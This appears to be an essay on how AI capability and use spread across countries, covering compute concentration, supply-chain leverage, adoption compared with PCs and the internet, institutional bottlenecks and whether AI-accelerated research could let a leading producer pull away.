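The United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. The remaining tenth was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. xAI trained Grok 4, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, on a cluster of about 200,000 chips, so the other countries together have enough computing power in principle to train strong models. But that computing power is spread among many owners, and most of it is probably already in use.

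Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants Europe to follow the example of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments helped create in 1970. Airbus is an encouraging precedent for cooperation but not for speed, because it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003.

### Using several suppliers

Using several suppliers is cheaper and quicker. The loss of Fable would have barely affected a firm that can move its work between models, as Airbnb can. But the suppliers need to be in different countries, because the American government restricted OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time. A European firm could use an American model for most work and keep a Chinese or French open-weight model ready on its own machines.

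Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that companies may stop releasing open-weight models. A firm would keep the copies it already had, but they would soon be out of date. Governments have reasons to encourage new releases, however. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that the United States support open models more strongly to counter the influence China hopes to gain from its own.

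### Leverage from the supply chain

Winter-Levy and colleagues think that controlling an essential part of the AI supply chain would help a country in almost every scenario, and most of all in Chokepoint World. The Netherlands has this kind of leverage through ASML's lithography machines, and Taiwan has it through TSMC, which makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips. An AI supplier would risk retaliation if it cut off either country.

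China has shown that threatening to restrict exports can work. In October 2025 it announced strict new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within about a month, China had suspended those controls, and the United States had suspended a rule extending its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Smaller countries have more trouble using their leverage. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by withholding them. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. The June order covered nationals of every foreign country, including the Netherlands and Taiwan.

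Leverage also takes effect slowly. A ban on lithography machines would take months or years to reduce chip production, while Anthropic cut off its customers within hours. A country also can't acquire such a position quickly. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors decades before they became essential to AI.

A country without a chokepoint can try to become an important partner to a country that produces AI. Forethought suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying shares in AI companies, and using so much AI that the companies would lose heavily if they cut the country off. The UAE has come closest to this, with its very large data centres and investments in American AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers such an alignment the most rational choice for some countries. It gives the junior partner quick access to the best technology, but leaves it exposed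 if relations sour or the larger country's priorities change.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this strategy makes the problem worse, because tying European industry to American laboratories would deepen its dependence on them. June's events partly support this view. Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers, but their spending gave them influence over the company, not over the government that issued the order.

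## Could AI break the pattern of earlier technologies?

AI has already broken one part of the historical pattern, because people took it up at work much sooner than they took up computers. Firms are still slow to reorganise around it, and similar slowness gave latecomers time to catch up with the inventors of earlier technologies. AI could also break the pattern if it speeds up AI research. The country with the best models could then pull further ahead every year, and its rivals might never make up the difference by using AI well.

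### How fast AI has spread

The best comparison with computers uses a question the US Census Bureau began asking in October 1984, whether people directly used a computer for their job. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked more than 10,000 working-age Americans a nearly identical question about generative AI in August and November 2024. About 26 percent of workers used it for their job two years after ChatGPT came out. In 1984, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job three years after the IBM PC came out.

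The three economists first concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. In the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they raised their estimates for late 2024 and concluded that AI had spread faster than the PC. When they included use at home, AI was well ahead of both the PC and the internet. They think cost is one reason. In the 1980s a family had to buy an expensive machine, and in the 1990s it also needed a modem and a contract with an internet provider. ChatGPT has a free version that runs on devices most people already own.

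American use has kept rising since then. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), a series on the St. Louis Fed's data site, puts it at 44.6 percent of working-age adults in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The latter figure is nearly twice Microsoft's estimate for the same quarter, so estimates of how fast AI is spreading depend on the measure as much as country rankings do.

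The answer also depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC in 1981 for computers and ChatGPT in 2022 for AI. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product. They start computers in 1977 with the Apple II and its rivals, the internet in 1995 with its commercial opening, and AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model.

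| Use at work in the United States | Share of workers | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computers, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

The choice of starting point hardly affects the comparison with computers, because computers and AI both took about four years to get from the first usable product to the mass market. At the same age, nearly twice the share of workers used AI as had used computers. The choice matters much more for the comparison with the internet. AI is about level with the internet if counted from GPT-2 but far ahead if counted from ChatGPT, since only 26 percent of workers used the internet in 2000, five years after it opened commercially. Starting from GPT-2 puts AI at a disadvantage, because hardly anyone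 outside research used it.

AI has many users, but it assists only a small share of work. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, it assisted 6.3 percent of American working hours in the second quarter of 2026. Electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power in 1904, eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened, which Esposito and Zhang use as the starting point for electricity. Working hours and factory power are different measures, but on these figures AI looks much more like electricity than its number of users suggests. The share of hours was 4.1 percent in late 2024. If it kept rising by about 1.3 points a year, it would reach a quarter of all working hours in about fifteen years.

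### Using AI and building work around it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case that AI's effects will arrive slowly. They expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but Narayanan estimates in slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that this will take decades. Their claim does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

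Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four stages into which Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and customs change to make full use of them. The internet has made the second stage very quick, because a company can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "deployment is not diffusion". By deployment they mean such a release, whereas a country's deployment lead comes from wide use. A release does not show how many people use the new ability, for how long or for what.

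Their examples come from 2025 and earlier. OpenAI's "thinking" models work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Eleven percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12 percent did in 2024.

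Some of this evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months but needed about a year to reach 200 million. Growth then picked up again, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count at least 700 million people using the leading AI systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the thinking models also counts against their argument. By their own account, use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to a thinking model automatically, a change by OpenAI that removed the barrier without users having to learn anything.

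Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that a better product cannot remove some limits on adoption. A doctor who relies on a wrong answer from AI can face a malpractice suit, and regulators have to approve medical devices. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the people involved know the harm caused by the delay. Earlier software has also sped up much of the work that AI is good at, so the remaining bottlenecks are often elsewhere. An architect may use AI to write a planning application in ten minutes instead of a day, but if the council takes three months to decide, the house is built only a day sooner. In law, they expect some of the gains to vanish because each side will use AI to produce more documents for the other to read.

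A survey of individual tasks supports the idea that AI use is wide but not deep. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they did with generative AI. In about 80 percent of occupations, more than a fifth of workers used it. But no task had a usage rate above 70 percent, and Equitable Growth's summary of the study (2026) reports that fewer than 3 percent of tasks had a rate of at least 50 percent.

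Bick and colleagues expect AI use to deepen. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and people whose main tasks suit AI also use it for their other tasks. People seem to make the effort to learn AI when the benefit is obvious, and then do not have to repeat that effort for other tasks.

### Weak institutions or weak AI?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks people blame slow institutions for AI's slow spread when the cause is the technology's own shortcomings. In the podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", using a slang term for a comforting excuse.

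Patel starts from the fact that firms hire strangers all the time. A skilled immigrant can be useful within weeks, without anyone redesigning the economy first. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Hiring a person is risky, but a firm could start another copy of an AI it already trusted. Because office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, Patel reasons that firms would spend trillions a year on AI that good. They spent far less, so he concludes that AI could not yet do the work.

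He thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. One biologist he met spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI company could train a model to do this, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. Most jobs contain many small tasks like this, and they change from day to day.

The comparison with immigrants is weaker than it looks. Experienced doctors who move to another country often have to requalify before they can treat patients, which is the kind of limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A firm can also discipline an employee, and a court can hold that employee responsible, but nobody has yet settled how either would work for an AI agent.

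The events of 2026 support Patel's point that weak institutions were not the main obstacle to adopting AI. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, while laws, schools and management changed very little. Better models are the most likely cause. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy expected AI agents to need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

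But programming has few of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Programmers can test code by running it, they need no licence, and their work is already on a computer. In other work, institutions seem to matter more. In Bick and colleagues' task survey, clerical workers used AI less than their type of work would predict, and the researchers suggest that privacy and compliance rules were part of the reason. People with more freedom to organise their own work used it more than predicted. Gaps in AI's abilities cannot easily explain why two people doing the same task differ so much, since both can use the same chatbot.

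AI's missing abilities are therefore probably the main reason firms have not bought it in place of employees, while rules, habits and management do more to explain why employees use it so unevenly.

Reliability is part of both explanations. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task without an error only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will do so 82 percent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on who is harmed by the failures. A marketing department may accept that rate for draft advertisements, but a pharmacy cannot accept it for prescriptions.

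Results from firms show modest gains. The FRED Blog reports that American workers thought AI saved them 2.2 percent of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent in late 2024. Such estimates can be badly wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since that trial, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

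Studies that do not depend on workers' impressions also find gains. Bick and colleagues found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States, but they could not establish that AI was the cause. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 Atlanta Fed paper found that firms had productivity gains that varied by sector, with few job losses. These gains are too small to suggest that AI has avoided the usual delay, but they have appeared sooner than the gains from electricity did.

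### Agents that install themselves

AI could shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganisation itself, which no earlier technology could do. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can already rewrite old software, clean up customer records and explain a new procedure to staff. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed up its own spread by filling the role that skilled workers played with earlier technologies.

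This would matter most to small firms. The 20-employee firm in an earlier example needed five years to recover the $50,000 cost of connecting AI to its records. If an agent did the job for $5,000, the firm would recover the cost in six months.

People still do much of this work. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their business. Agents have become far more independent since then. In May 2026, discussing Google's announcement that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted that teams of agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But the prompt was many thousands of lines long, so someone had to work out in detail what the agents should build. A hospital or insurer that wants to reorganise has to do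 the same.

Agents also cannot authorize their own use. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce an AI system, 14 to connect computers and train staff and 10 for approval, contracts and talks with unions. If agents did the first part in a day, the hospital would finish more than twice as fast, but it would still need 10 months.

AI agents that could install themselves would make Ding's skill infrastructure less important, because a country short of engineers could import the skill along with the model and catch up. Countries held back by slow regulators or poor management would still lag. If open-weight models could install themselves reliably, importing countries would gain the most, but if only the newest frontier models could, their producers would control how quickly other countries reorganised.

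### Could the leading producer pull away?

The second objection to the historical argument is that a production lead may compound. In the version that worries people most, a laboratory builds a model good enough to help with AI research. That model helps build a better one sooner, which then helps even more. The laboratory may keep its best models to itself, so outsiders might see little until it is far ahead. Sarma and colleagues note that this could happen before the wider economy has changed much.

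A simple formula shows why the early gains would be small and the later ones very large. If every part of the research is necessary, and AI does its part in no time, then:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that AI does)

| Share of research work done by AI | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

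The 26 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It is the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude led in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, which takes time, so the real speed-up was probably below 1.35. The estimate also rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. However, the formula may understate the speed-up, because cheap AI labour lets a laboratory try experiments that it would never have paid people to run.

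The growth in Anthropic's share is more striking than its current level. The share would pass one half early in 2027 if it kept rising at the same pace. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their slower forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, though leading a piece of work under supervision is not the same as automating it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually strong result for one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

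About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but both accounts may be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory could need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady.

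Sarma and colleagues describe a group of researchers who expect bottlenecks of this kind to last. Even an AI that could do every researcher's job would have to wait for chips, data and the results of long training runs. If waiting took up half of a project, the formula would limit the speed-up to a factor of two, however good the AI became.

Faster research would not necessarily lengthen the leader's head start, because its rivals would also have AI. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. Suppose that each side's research speeds up as its own models improve, so that China follows the same path seven months later. The lag would stay at seven months, but the gap in ability could become very large, because more progress would happen in that time. At 1.35 times the old speed, seven months of research would produce what used to take nine and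 a half months, and at ten times the old speed, what used to take nearly six years.

Rivals can reduce the lag by copying. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the main techniques are well known and that other countries can match the best models within months. Patel also expects no company to pull far ahead. The three leading companies have kept overtaking one another, and none of the supposed advantages, such as more users or more AI-generated training data, has let one of them pull away. He suspects that staff changing jobs, rumours and reverse engineering spread each advance.

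This is better evidence about companies than about countries. The leading companies Patel means are all American, and they could compete fiercely with each other while the American lead over other countries grows. The recent report that China's lag may have grown is weak evidence of this. But the lag has often varied, and export controls could have lengthened it even if AI research played no part.

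Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improving AI would overturn their argument, since better code cannot remove limits outside the AI system. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### What users give back to producers

Wide use also helps producers, most directly through revenue, which gives laboratories a reason to release their best models. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 even with income from customers, and a laboratory that used its best model only for research would have to persuade investors to cover the missing income. But laboratories also have a reason to hold models back, because a chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time.

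Users also give AI models experience to learn from. Patel describes an idea from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which AI agents do many different jobs and bring what they learn back to one shared model. If that worked, the most widely used model would improve fastest, so deployment would directly strengthen production. Patel expects this kind of learning to arrive gradually, over five to ten years, with other laboratories copying each step.

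A country does not automatically get these benefits by using AI. When a Singaporean bank pays for an American model and reports the model's mistakes, an American company gets the money and the lessons. In China, by contrast, hundreds of millions of people use Chinese services, and their use pays for and improves Chinese models. An importing country can keep more of the lessons if its firms fine-tune open-weight models on their own records.

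### What would show that the pattern had broken

The historical pattern would hold if people still had to do most of the reorganising and importers could buy or download models nearly as good as the best. It would fail if AI agents did most of the reorganising, which could help importers, or if research became so fast that even a short lag meant much weaker models, which would favour producers.

| Evidence | If the old pattern holds | If AI breaks it |
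|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours that AI assists, 6.3% in the United States in mid-2026 | Rises by a point or two a year | Rises by ten points or more in a year, including in hospitals and courts |
| Small firms with few specialists | Stay well behind large firms | Catch up within a year or two |
| Productivity | Rises mainly in firms that have reorganised | Rises soon after each better model, even in firms that changed little themselves |
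| Progress at the leading laboratories | Stays steady as AI does more of the research | Speeds up as AI does more of the research |
| Models a few months behind the best | Remain good enough for most work | Stop being a useful substitute |

The survey figure for the first row could stay low while AI took over whole tasks, because an agent that processes invoices overnight does not assist anyone's working hours. To detect this, researchers would have to ask firms what work their agents finish alone. Evidence on the fourth row depends on what the laboratories choose to disclose. Sarma and colleagues want them to measure AI's part in their research in a standard way, but expect each company to hesitate to publish before its competitors do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published figures, but one measured the share of research that AI led and the other the share of code changes that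 needed a person, so outsiders cannot tell which company is further along.
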